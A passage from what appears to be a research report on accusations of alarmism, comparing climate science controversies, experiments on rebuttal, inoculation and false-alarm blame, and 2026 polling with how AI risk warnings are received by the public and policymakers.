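| Size | Trust down 9 points, partly because of the emails | A sharp jump in sceptical searches |
| Duration | Unknown, since the second survey came within weeks | A few months at most |
| Who changed | Mainly conservatives and individualists | Unknown, since searches are anonymous |

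The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest, because one measured opinion just after the scandal and the other shows that attention to it quickly faded. In later surveys by Leiserowitz's group, the share of respondents who believed warming was happening climbed back to 70% by September 2012. Search data can't establish that trust recovered, though, because people who have decided that climate change is a fraud have no need to keep looking it up. *Trust in Scientists*, by Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, found no meaningful change in trust in environmental scientists to begin with.

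Some groups reacted more strongly or for longer. Maibach (2011) found that the emails had undermined belief in global warming among American television weather presenters. More of the public trusted these presenters on the subject than trusted the mainstream news media. Sceptical blogs' interest in the affair was still growing five years later, according to DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014).

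General interest in global warming had been falling since 2007, long before the emails. Myron Ebell said in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Public interest in climate change declining, but unaffected by recent scandals* that "alarmists" had put people off by hyping their claims. Anderegg thought the recession was a more likely cause, but it isn't possible to tell from search volumes which explanation is right.

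The burst of searches ended months before the Muir Russell inquiry reported, so the exoneration almost certainly reached a much smaller audience than the accusation had.

### "Erring on the side of least drama"

Critics who think climate scientists exaggerate on purpose often quote Stephen Schneider, who said that scientists had to "offer up scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts. They usually leave out what he said next, that each scientist must balance being effective against being honest, and "I hope that means being both". Schneider was describing a dilemma and didn't recommend lying, but he did admit that scientists are tempted to play up the danger and play down their doubts.

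*Climate change prediction*, a 2013 paper by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues that discusses the quotation, argues that scientists are biased toward understatement. It says they value restraint and so demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one, a tendency it calls "erring on the side of least drama".

Its best evidence concerns sea level. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 the sea rose 3.3 millimetres a year. When the IPCC prepared its 2007 report, ice sheets had begun to change faster than any model could simulate. It could have used the models with warnings attached, offered rough estimates by simpler methods, or described its figure as a probable minimum. Instead it assumed that the flow of ice into the sea would stay roughly constant, and projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century.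 The next report, in 2013, included faster flow, and the top of its range was nearly a metre.

An earlier false alarm may have taught some scientists this caution. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. NASA had the chemistry right, but the winter was warmer than expected and no hole formed. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would not issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". A hole did form in 2011, after an exceptionally cold winter in the upper atmosphere. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues in an interview that he suspected many IPCC authors privately expected worse than they had published.

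This evidence is a good answer to the claim that climate scientists always exaggerate, but it is much weaker as proof of a general bias. The paper relies on few comparisons, and some overlap, since melting ice contributes to sea level rise. Hausfather and colleagues' test of temperature projections suggests no bias in either direction. The IPCC authors who left out faster ice flow said they lacked the evidence to estimate it, and honest scientists with no particular leaning toward caution might have made the same choice.

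The argument is also easy to misuse. A reader who believes it might revise every official forecast upward, but nobody can say by how much. And when scientists accused of exaggerating reply that things are even worse than they said, a suspicious listener will take the reply as further exaggeration.

### Did the accusation make scientists timid?

Brysse and colleagues doubted that fear of critics was the main cause of understatement, because the pattern was international and began before the worst attacks. Two years later, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, Oreskes and three other colleagues argued in a paper called "Seepage" that sceptics' talking points had seeped into the scientists' own work.

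Lewandowsky, in *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*, describes three ways this could happen. People who know a stereotype about their group try not to confirm it, so a scientist who expects to be called an alarmist may play down a risk. Scientists may also overestimate how many people agree with a loud minority, and so keep quiet. And people tend to think propaganda affects only others, so they don't guard against it.

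The paper's example is the "pause", a period of slower warming after 1998. Sceptics said global warming had stopped. Scientists disagreed, but they adopted the word and published many papers explaining the slowdown. Lewandowsky takes these papers as a sign of seepage because, he says, an equally long spell of unusually fast warming, from 1992 to 2007, had prompted no comparable effort to explain "catastrophic" warming.

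Richard Betts of the UK Met Office objected that scientists had studied short-term variation in the 1990s, and found it "perplexing" that the paper seemed to take no account of this work (quoted in HotWhopper 2015, a blog hostile to climate sceptics). Betts added that fast warming after 1992 had needed little explanation because the planet was recovering from the cooling caused by a volcanic eruption. Lewandowsky replied that Betts had the wrong period in mind, since a volcano can't account for fifteen years of fast warming. He also quoted papers that presented the slowdown as a challenge to the prevailing view, although all of them concluded that warming would continue.

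Lewandowsky's reply addresses the volcano but doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Most models had projected more warming than thermometers showed after 1998, and scientists are supposed to investigate such mismatches, no matter who else is discussing them. In 2016 John Fyfe and colleagues argued in *Nature Climate Change* that the slowdown was real and worth studying. One of those colleagues was Mann, whom critics have not intimidated into silence.

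There is better evidence that some individual scientists soften what they say in public. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University told Lewandowsky that he had been attacked for his statements about climate change and couldn't help thinking that this "causes me to water down what I say". Measuring how common this is would require comparing what many scientists believe with what they publish.

### Disowning exaggeration by allies

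In July 2017 *New York* magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth", David Wallace-Wells's article about what climate change might do in the worst case. It became the most-read article in the magazine's history. Within days, Mann criticised its claim that satellite data showed the planet warming more than twice as fast as scientists had thought. He pointed out that the study behind the claim had merely brought one low satellite record into line with the others. He and two co-authors then argued in the *Washington Post* that "doomist" stories were as harmful as denial because they persuade people that nothing can be done.

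RealClimate also published a guest article, *Denial and Alarmism in the Near-Term Extinction and Collapse Debate* (McIntosh, 2020), that treats alarmism as a problem alongside denial.

When scientists disown an exaggeration, they make the public record more accurate and show that they apply their standards to people on their own side. Nobody seems to have measured whether this wins over critics, and the signs are discouraging. Trump's posts in September 2026 did not distinguish between the IPCC and people who said everyone would be dead in twelve years. Mann's rebuke could also easily have led readers to conclude that scientists disapproved of discussing worst cases at all, because Wallace-Wells had based most of his article on published research and had said that he was describing worst cases. Mann also had little evidence for his own strong claim that doomism does as much harm as denial.

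### Answering the Energy Department

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited the Energy Department's 2025 report when it proposed repealing the "endangerment finding", its 2009 decision that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions of those gases from vehicles.

The department allowed 30 days for comments. Robert Kopp of Rutgers University, who says the report misrepresented his research, told The Guardian that scientists organised their own review once it was clear the department would not (*Trump team's contentious climate report makes a mockery of science*, 2025). More than 85 scientists, led by Dessler and Kopp, wrote over 400 pages. That is about seventeen reviewers for each of the report's authors, which gives some idea of how much work it takes to answer a document in full.

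The review went through the report claim by claim. For example, the report found "no obvious acceleration" in sea level rise but gave no statistical analysis. Dessler and Kopp answered that the global rate more than doubled between 1992 and 2024, from about 2 to 4.6 millimetres a year. The review also found that nearly 11% of the report's references cited work by its own five authors, compared with 2.4% in the equivalent IPCC volume. The reviewers conceded that they had probably made mistakes of their own in the time available.

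Steven Koonin and Judith Curry, who both worked on the report, said they welcomed the response. Koonin called it the kind of discussion he had hoped for (The Japan Times, 2025). But in *DOE Climate Assessment Report* (2025), Curry also complained of "whining and posturing" in the wider reaction and asked whether the American Meteorological Society, which had criticised the report, really wanted to see research budgets cut further.

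On 12 February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding anyway. But it said in a footnote to the final rule that it was not relying on the report "in light of concerns raised by some commenters", according to Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*. The EPA argued instead that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority to regulate vehicles' greenhouse gas emissions in response to climate change.

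The scientists won the scientific argument but did not prevent the repeal. Their review was also not the only challenge to the report. The National Academies had published a 135-page review concluding that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009. Two weeks before the repeal, a federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had broken the law on advisory committees when it set up the group, according to Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). Dessler thinks the agency dropped the report because it could not have defended it in court. If he is right, the scientists' review helped by making the report a legal liability, whether or not it changed any official's mind.

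The dispute continues in court. Some twenty states and their allies complained in a July 2026 motion that the EPA had replaced the report with a new analysis that nobody had been able to comment on. Menton (2026) quotes and ridicules the motion in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*.

### Experiments on rebuttal and forewarning

Some scientists worry that answering a bad argument only spreads it. Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch tested this in six experiments with 1,773 people, published in 2019. Most were about vaccination and one was about climate change. Participants followed a discussion in which someone rejected the science. Depending on the version, a defender of the science either gave no rebuttal or responded by correcting the facts, exposing the misleading technique (such as demanding that a vaccine be perfectly safe), or doing both.

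Leaving the claims unanswered had the worst effect on the audience's attitudes. Correcting the facts and exposing the technique each reduced the damage, though neither reliably removed it, and doing both was no better than doing one. Rebuttal did not backfire, even among American conservatives. However, these effects were measured only minutes later. In a 2022 study of misinformation about Covid-19 vaccines, Schmid and Betsch found that written rebuttals reduced false beliefs but did not make people more willing to be vaccinated. A follow-up cast doubt on how long the benefit lasts.

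Other researchers have tried warning people beforehand, which they call inoculation. John Cook, Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker ran two experiments on Americans in 2017. In the first, with 714 people, a news article that gave sceptics equal space with climate scientists led readers to underestimate how much scientists agree. The second, with about 400 people, used a real petition whose organisers claim that 31,000 Americans with science degrees reject the case for human-caused warming. Few of the signatories are climate scientists. Some participants first read a warning about "fake experts", illustrated with an old cigarette advertisement citing endorsements from 20,679 physicians. The petition made supporters of free markets more sceptical about climate change, but not if they had read the warning.

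Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested the same petition on 2,167 people in another 2017 study. Participants estimated what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, before and after reading different material.

| What people read | Change in their estimate |
|---|---|
| 97% of climate scientists agree | +20 points |
| The petition | −9 points |
| The 97% message, then the petition | About 0 |
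| The same, with a brief warning in between | +6.5 points |
| The same, with a detailed explanation in between | +13 points |

The detailed explanation therefore preserved about two-thirds of the gain that the petition would otherwise have erased. Matt Williams and Christina Bond largely reproduced these results in 2020, and Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that the protection was still present a week later.

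In 2023, in a much larger test, Tobia Spampatti and colleagues tried six kinds of inoculation on 6,816 people in 12 countries, then showed them a series of real misleading statements about climate change. The statements weakened people's belief in climate change and their support for action, and the inoculations gave almost no protection. Most of the six did not explain a specific misleading technique, so the test did not exactly replicate Cook's experiment. But it was closer to ordinary life, where people usually meet many bad arguments without a warning about each one.

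### Mann in court

In July 2012 Simberg wrote that Mann "could be said to be the Jerry Sandusky of climate science", and accused him of having "molested and tortured data". Sandusky, a Penn State football coach, had just been convicted of sexually abusing children. Two days later the columnist Mark Steyn repeated the comparison on the website of *National Review*. Mann sued both men and their publishers for defamation.

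Michigan Public's *Climate scientist Michael Mann wins defamation case against conservative writers* (2024) reported that a jury in Washington found against both writers on 8 February 2024, after nearly twelve years. It awarded Mann $1 from each in compensation, plus punitive damages of $1 million from Steyn and $1,000 from Simberg. To find against them, the jury had to conclude that they had published false statements, either knowing they were false or recklessly disregarding whether they were true.

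In March 2025 the judge cut the punitive damages against Steyn to $5,000, which reduced Mann's total award to $6,002. Because the court had dismissed some of Mann's claims, it also ordered him to pay legal costs of about $530,000 to *National Review* and $477,000 to Simberg and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which had published Simberg's post. *National Review* gave up its share in return for Mann dropping his appeal against it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sanctions Award to Defendants in Mann v. Steyn Defamation Case* (2026).

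The judge also punished Mann for misconduct at the trial. His lawyers had shown the jury a chart listing a lost research grant of $9,713,924, although they had corrected the figure to $112,000 before the trial. D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion to Reconsider* (22 January 2026) confirmed the finding of bad faith and requires Mann to pay the two writers about $28,000 more, based on the figures in the Climate Litigation Database's *Mann v. National Review, Inc*. After the original ruling in March 2025, Mann wrote on X that neither he nor his lawyers had done anything wrong, and his lawyer said that Mann was appealing the cut in damages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The case was ready for appeal at the end of January 2026, according to Hot Air's *Mann v. Steyn* (2026), a commentary that sides with the writers. Mann's award is now $6,002, and he owes about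 $505,000 unless a higher court intervenes.

The verdict established that a writer can't freely accuse a named scientist of fraud, but the jury didn't have to decide whether climate forecasts are alarmist. Lawsuits can also frighten honest critics. When the Supreme Court declined to stop the case in 2019, Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that it raised important questions about the freedom to use harsh language in public debate. And a scientist who complains that others misrepresented his data is especially harmed by a finding that he misled a jury with a number.

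### What AI risk researchers can use

AI risk researchers can correct errors quickly without a long record or a consensus, and the AI Futures Project already grades its own forecasts in public. Pachauri's dismissal of criticism as "voodoo science" shows the risk of failing to correct errors quickly. AI risk researchers can also publish scores for their forecasts of capabilities and incidents, though these will cover only a few years, while climate modellers have half a century of forecasts to score.

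AI risk researchers mostly can't use the best-tested form of inoculation, which depends on telling people that 97% of experts agree. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues found that the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more, depending on the wording of the question. AI risk researchers can truthfully say that many experts think the danger is real, but not that experts agree a catastrophe is likely. They would also be exaggerating if they equated a critic such as Gary Marcus with someone who denies that the planet is warming.

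Exposing a misleading technique doesn't require a consensus. Anyone can point out that Coxon wrote "could" and that Trump changed it to "is going to", or that a list of failed predictions contains only failures. The same criticism applies to AI risk researchers who list only the warnings that came true.

AI risk researchers can also disown exaggeration, though it is harder for them than it was for Mann, who could show that Wallace-Wells had misread a study. When Yudkowsky says that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone, he is stating a considered opinion. Hubinger can say that he disagrees and by how much, but he can't look up a measurement to correct Yudkowsky.

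The "least drama" argument is hard to support for AI. Forecasters have underestimated AI's capabilities, but nobody has a series of measured harms that turned out worse than AI risk researchers predicted. The argument appeals to people who, like Coxon, think their colleagues are hiding their fear, but that claim is closer to seepage. It would also be fairly easy to test. A pollster could anonymously ask employees of AI companies for their estimates and compare the answers with what the companies' staff say in public.

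A lawsuit would be a poor answer to "doomer", which is an opinion and an insult, not an accusation of fraud. Point-by-point rebuttal is more promising when a government publishes its reasons. Dessler and Kopp's review had some effect because American law obliges the EPA to consider comments before it makes a rule, and lets opponents sue if it doesn't. People who post that the danger from AI is a hoax have no such obligation to consider comments.

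## Effects on the public and on people who consider warning

Someone who warns of a disaster with a 5% chance of happening will look mistaken 19 times out of 20, even if the estimate is right. People who foresee this may keep quiet. Andrew Dessler said attacks made him water down his statements about the climate, but one scientist's account can't show how common this is. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies of the problem, with 5,342 participants in all.

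### Warning in public and anonymously

In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risk who saw a 5% chance of a dangerous new virus emerging within three years. The virus would kill millions of people unless society first spent $10 billion on a vaccine. By the *C*/*L* rule, the vaccine is worth buying if the outbreak would do more than $200 billion of harm, and the harm from millions of deaths easily exceeds that.

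Half the participants would have to warn under their own names and half could do so anonymously. The experimenters assured both groups that decision-makers would take them seriously. On a seven-point scale, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in public and 5.25 anonymously. Worry about blame averaged 4.12 in public and 2.90 anonymously. Fear of blame therefore made participants less willing to warn, but those who had to use their own names still leaned towards warning on average.

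A second study tested whether the low probability was the problem. Participants imagined a storm that was either very unlikely (1%) but would kill 100 million people, or almost certain (99%) but would kill one million, so the expected number of deaths was almost the same. When the storm was unlikely, they were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously (3.67 against 3.24). Participants in China were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity in both cases.

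Elected officials showed a weaker version of the same pattern. In Study 3, 498 local policymakers in the United States imagined writing a newspaper article about a threat to their municipality's revenue, either a 1% chance of losing $100 million or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. Their average inclination to sign the article, on a five-point scale, was 3.87 for the unlikely loss and 4.14 for the likely one, so most would apparently have signed in either case.

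Study 4 is the most relevant to AI. In it, 500 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences answered questions about two AI risks that were equally important to prepare for, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but moderate. Their fear of criticism for warning averaged 3.56 for the severe risk and 2.96 for the moderate one. This is good evidence that AI researchers expect more criticism for warning about catastrophe than about, say, job losses. But the study measured only their worry, so it doesn't show how many would keep quiet.

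Most of these responses concern imagined situations, in which speaking up has no consequences, so people may overestimate their own courage. An expert who believed that millions of lives were at stake, though, might care less about looking foolish. Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks spoke up under their own names in September 2026, but nobody knows how many colleagues with similar fears said nothing.

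Coxon spoke first, and Hubinger and Marks followed the same night. This fits another of Caviola and colleagues' results, that people are much more willing to warn about an unlikely risk if someone else already has. Joint letters may work for the same reason. In a simulation, a few people who were more worried than the rest, or cared less about their reputations, could set off a cascade of warnings. But the first person to speak is likely to be among the most worried, so the public may hear the highest estimates first.

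### Blame after a false alarm

People who expect to be blamed for a false alarm are right. In Study 8, judges and lawyers thought a decision to warn was less justifiable if the danger did not appear. This is outcome bias, the mistake of judging a decision by its result. Judges and lawyers should be better than most at avoiding it, since they often decide whether someone acted reasonably on limited information.

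A decade without a disaster should only slightly lower a reader's confidence in a forecaster who gave a 10% chance of one, and should lower it even less if the figure was 5%, so an audience that blames the forecaster heavily is making a mistake.

Study 9 suggests a partial remedy. Participants found warners more trustworthy and less blameworthy after the danger failed to appear if they had said that the risk was unlikely but worth addressing. Hubinger's "more than 10%" should therefore protect him somewhat, but only if people remember the number, and critics had changed "could" to "is going to" within a week of Coxon's post.

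Caviola and colleagues also propose a system through which experts could warn anonymously. It could publish their arguments and qualifications while keeping their names secret. This would help people who fear ridicule, but it would also remove some useful evidence. Coxon gave up equity to speak, which is a reason to think he was sincere. An anonymous expert gives up nothing and can't acquire a record of false alarms. Fear of blame usefully discourages careless warnings, but it also discourages careful warnings about a 1% risk, however bad the disaster would be.

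### How listeners respond to false alarms

In a laboratory study, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn tested the common assumption that false alarms teach the public to ignore warnings. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided on each of 60 winter nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%.

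Most of the students received advice from a computer program, and the experimenters varied its level of caution. Temperatures reached freezing on 18 of the 60 nights. The table uses the fuller results in LeClerc (2014), *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, which cover 354 students. A compliance score of 1.00 means that students acted the same as those who received no advice.

| Chance of a freeze at which the program advised salting | Warnings | False alarms | Freezes without a warning | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
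|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Even the best advice, at 20%, was a false alarm on 29 of 45 occasions. When a precaution is a small burden compared with the loss it could prevent, a good adviser will often raise false alarms, so a high rate of them doesn't show incompetence.

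Students who received nine more false alarms than the best advice would have produced still trusted the program less, followed it less and made worse decisions. The effect was moderate, and LeClerc and Joslyn call false alarms a "subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to heed warnings, according to Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). But making the program less cautious wasn't a good solution. At 40% it missed 11 of the 18 freezes, and its advice no longer influenced the students overall, although they trusted this version slightly more than any other.

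Telling students the probability of a freeze along with the advice helped more. Among those who received the best advice, the compliance score rose from 1.11 to 1.20 when they could also see the probability, and their decisions improved.

This result is hard to apply to AI. The students learned how far to trust one adviser from 60 nights of experience, and nobody can learn about human extinction that way. Critics who cite Paul Ehrlich against Hubinger are also asking the audience to distrust one person because of another person's false alarm, an inference the experiment didn't test.

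### When the danger is rare

A second experiment in LeClerc's dissertation is closer to the case of AI, and its result is less encouraging for people who state probabilities. In it, 286 students played a similar game, but on one night there was a danger of extreme cold, at or below 0°F (−18°C). Protecting the roads that night cost $2,000 and leaving them unprotected could cost $12,000, so protecting them was worthwhile if the chance of extreme cold was about 17% or more.

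Some students saw only the expected temperature. Others also saw the probability of extreme cold, and a third group saw how much greater the odds were than on a typical winter night. LeClerc varied the danger between groups. This table gives the share of students who took the precaution.

| Chance of extreme cold | Temperature only | With the probability | With the comparison to a typical night |
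|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 83% | 29% | 91% |

Each percentage comes from only about two dozen students, but the pattern is clear. A 31% chance of extreme cold made the precaution worth the money, yet fewer than a third of the students who saw the probability took it. The rest may have taken "31%" to mean that extreme cold probably wouldn't happen, which was true but the wrong basis for the decision.

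Stating a probability makes an AI risk researcher's warning more accurate and protects the researcher, but it may make listeners less likely to act. A 10% chance of extinction could sound reassuring to someone who had assumed the experts were certain it would happen. The comparison with a typical night was more persuasive, but it also led 41% of students to take the precaution when it wasn't worthwhile. AI risk researchers can't honestly make such a comparison, because it requires a historical frequency and there have been no AI catastrophes to count.

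The experiment doesn't establish how people respond to warnings about AI. The students stood to lose a small cash prize, and people might respond differently to a 10% chance of losing their lives. Still, the result is a reason to explain why a 10% risk deserves action, rather than assume that people will see this from the number alone.

### Which personal attacks work

Critics attack the people who warn as well as their forecasts. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues compared several kinds of attack in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018). First 439 college students and then 199 American adults read scientific claims on unfamiliar subjects, such as the claim that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with a criticism of the research or of the scientist. The table shows how much each criticism changed people's attitude to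 the claim on a six-point scale.

| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The research had a flaw | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this research | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in earlier research | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist had a conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
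| Other researchers thought the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

The first four criticisms all lowered belief, and the differences between them were too small to be reliable. A conflict of interest lowered belief about as much as a flaw in the research. The last two criticisms had no clear effect. People therefore seem to care much more about whether a scientist is honest and free of conflicts of interest than about whether other scientists think the scientist is careless.

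If this carries over to AI, "doomer" may be one of the less effective attacks. It mostly disparages a person's judgment or temperament, so it is closer to calling them "sloppy" than to accusing them of fraud. Calling the warnings a hoax or a psyop attacks honesty, as does claiming that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations. During Climategate, critics also attacked scientists' honesty, and Americans' trust in scientists fell by nine points around that time, though the emails explain only part of the fall.

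There are good reasons to be cautious about this comparison. Barnes and colleagues chose obscure subjects so that participants would have no firm opinions, and they presented each criticism as a fact, with no reply. People who hear Trump call AI warnings a hoax usually have an opinion of Trump already. A paid consultant to a foot powder company also has an obvious motive to claim that the powder prevents cancer, while an AI company's motive for claiming that its product could kill people is less obvious.

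A reminder of failed predictions is harder to classify. Listeners might treat it as a remark about competence and ignore it, or they might treat it as evidence against the claim, and such evidence did lower belief. The effect could also depend on whether the failed predictions were the forecaster's own or someone else's, as when Ehrlich's predictions of famine are used against Hubinger.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

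Some critics who are worried about AI's current harms think that talk of extinction distracts the public from them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each treatment group read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none.

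The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people in every group thought more likely than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a possible sign of distraction. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

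So the distraction argument is weak as a claim about what readers think just after seeing a few headlines, but it could still be right about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects political agendas, funding or the attention of regulators. The experiments also did not test whether years of unfulfilled extinction warnings will make people discount AI's other dangers too.

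Concern also doesn't necessarily lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who write as campaigners, argue that messages centred on extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote this ten months before Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people. If they are right, warnings about extinction may fail to move the public for reasons unrelated to insults or failed predictions.

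None of these experimenters showed people the words "doomer" or "alarmist", or a list of failed predictions, and then asked them about AI, so their results are indirect evidence about whether such rhetoric works.

### Polls before and after Trump's posts

Trump's posts of 14 and 21 September 2026 reached a public already uneasy about AI. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) asked similar questions in two polls in May and early June. After both posts, the AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development, and Labow (2026) reported the poll in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

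| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Share who said AI was moving too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | Democrats 71%, independents 59%, Republicans 66% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64%; Democrats 76%, Republicans 54% |

The posts did not persuade most Americans that AI should go faster. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which even most Republicans thought development was too fast. In the same poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

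The party figures are more tempting for anyone who thinks the posts worked. Between the early summer and late September, the Republican share fell by 12 points while the Democratic share rose by 5. A standard way to estimate the effect of an event on one group is to subtract the change in a comparison group:

(54 − 66) − (76 − 71) = −17 points.

This calculation would show the effect of the posts only under three doubtful assumptions: that Republican and Democratic opinion would otherwise have changed by the same amount, that the posts had no effect on Democrats, and that the two polls measured the same thing.

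The polls came from different companies, which recruit people and word questions differently. Pollsters also disagree about whether to count independents who lean towards a party as its supporters. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. AP-NORC's margin was 2.9 points for all adults, but if about a third of respondents were Republicans, it was roughly 5 points for that group.

Small changes in the available answers can matter just as much. In Pew's February poll, 63% of people said "too quickly" and 16% said they weren't sure. Among those who gave an opinion, the share who said "too quickly" was 75%. AP-NORC's results include almost no undecided respondents. Its 64% is one point higher than Pew's figure if one counts Pew's undecided respondents, and about ten points lower if one excludes them.

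Other events between the polls could also have changed opinions, and not necessarily in the same direction for both parties. Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei and other company leaders called for a slowdown, and data centres became an issue in the midterm campaign. Democrats may also have become more worried because Trump told people not to be, which would widen the gap between the parties without changing Republicans' views.

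Democrats and Republicans already differed somewhat on AI before the posts. In February and March, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans were negative about it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a larger gap on a different question, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI "very serious". That poll ran on 18–21 September, beginning after Trump's first set of posts and ending on the day of the second, so it can't provide a clean comparison for either.

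*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys with different wordings for Our World in Data. All five found more Americans negative than positive about AI, so the general unease is hard to dismiss as an accident of wording. The comparison doesn't help show when opinion changed, however. Pew conducted its survey in June, before the posts, and found 52% more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned. A year earlier the figures were 50% and 10%, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

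Most of these poll questions aren't about extinction either. Someone can think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs, like the Minnesota truck driver who told Ortutay and Sanders he could picture self-driving lorries running up and down his motorway all day and night. He could give the pollster the same answer even if Trump convinced him that the extinction risk is a hoax.

Even a real fall in concern among Republicans would not show that the comparison with failed climate predictions caused it. The posts also called the warnings a hoax and promised great benefits from AI, and some readers may have followed a president they support. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to read a post with the climate comparison, the same post without it, or nothing about AI. The experimenters would then ask everyone how likely they think an AI catastrophe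 is, and ask again some weeks later to see whether any difference lasted.

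## Effects on funding and policy for population and climate

Researchers can't randomly assign governments to hear accusations of alarmism, so they have to infer the effect on budgets and laws from the records officials leave. This is difficult because politicians who cut a programme nearly always criticise it too, and the criticism may have nothing to do with why they cut it.

### A test for attributing a decision to rhetoric

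To judge whether the rhetoric affected a funding or policy decision, it helps to ask whether it came before the decision and whether the officials who decided gave it as a reason, especially in private, where they had less to gain from sounding persuasive. It also helps to ask whether something else, such as party politics or money, would explain the decision equally well, and what happened in similar cases where people made the same accusation but the decision went the other way.

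Since the late 1980s, critics have more or less continuously accused climate scientists of exaggerating. An accusation that constant can't by itself explain why climate spending fell in some years and rose in others.

The answers help to separate three possible effects.

| Effect of the rhetoric | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| It caused the decision | Officials were undecided or leaned the other way, and changed course after accepting the accusation |
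| It justified the decision | Officials had already decided for other reasons, then used the accusation to explain themselves |
| It had no visible effect | Officials heard the accusation and decided against it, or ignored it |

### Mexico City, 1984

At the 1974 United Nations population conference in Bucharest, the American delegation pressed poor countries to set targets for slower population growth. At the next conference, held in Mexico City in 1984, the Reagan administration's delegation called population growth "a neutral phenomenon". In its policy statement, the delegation blamed poverty mainly on government control of economies, and blamed "pseudo-scientific pessimism" in rich countries for an overreaction in the 1960s and 1970s. This charge of alarmism came after the famines Paul Ehrlich had forecast for the 1970s had failed to occur.

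The statement closely resembles the argument of Julian Simon's *The Ultimate Resource*, published three years earlier. The officials therefore gave existing rhetoric as a reason for their policy.

But the administration also had a reason unrelated to forecasts. The same statement announced that the United States would stop funding foreign organisations that performed or promoted abortion, even if those organisations used their own money for it. The political scientists Jason Finkle and Barbara Crane (1985), in *Ideology and Politics at Mexico City*, traced the new position to domestic politics in an election year. Opponents of abortion wanted the funding rule, and free-market conservatives in the White House supplied an economic argument that made population programmes seem less urgent.

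American spending on family planning abroad is a good way to compare the two explanations. If officials had concluded that population growth did no harm, they should have wanted to spend less on slowing it. The US aid agency's spending on population programmes rose from roughly $240 million in fiscal year 1984 to roughly $290 million in 1985, fell to around $235 million in 1987, and exceeded $540 million by 1995. The administration did stop funding the International Planned Parenthood Federation, because it would not accept the abortion rule, and the UN's population fund, because of its work in China, where the government was coercing women into abortions.

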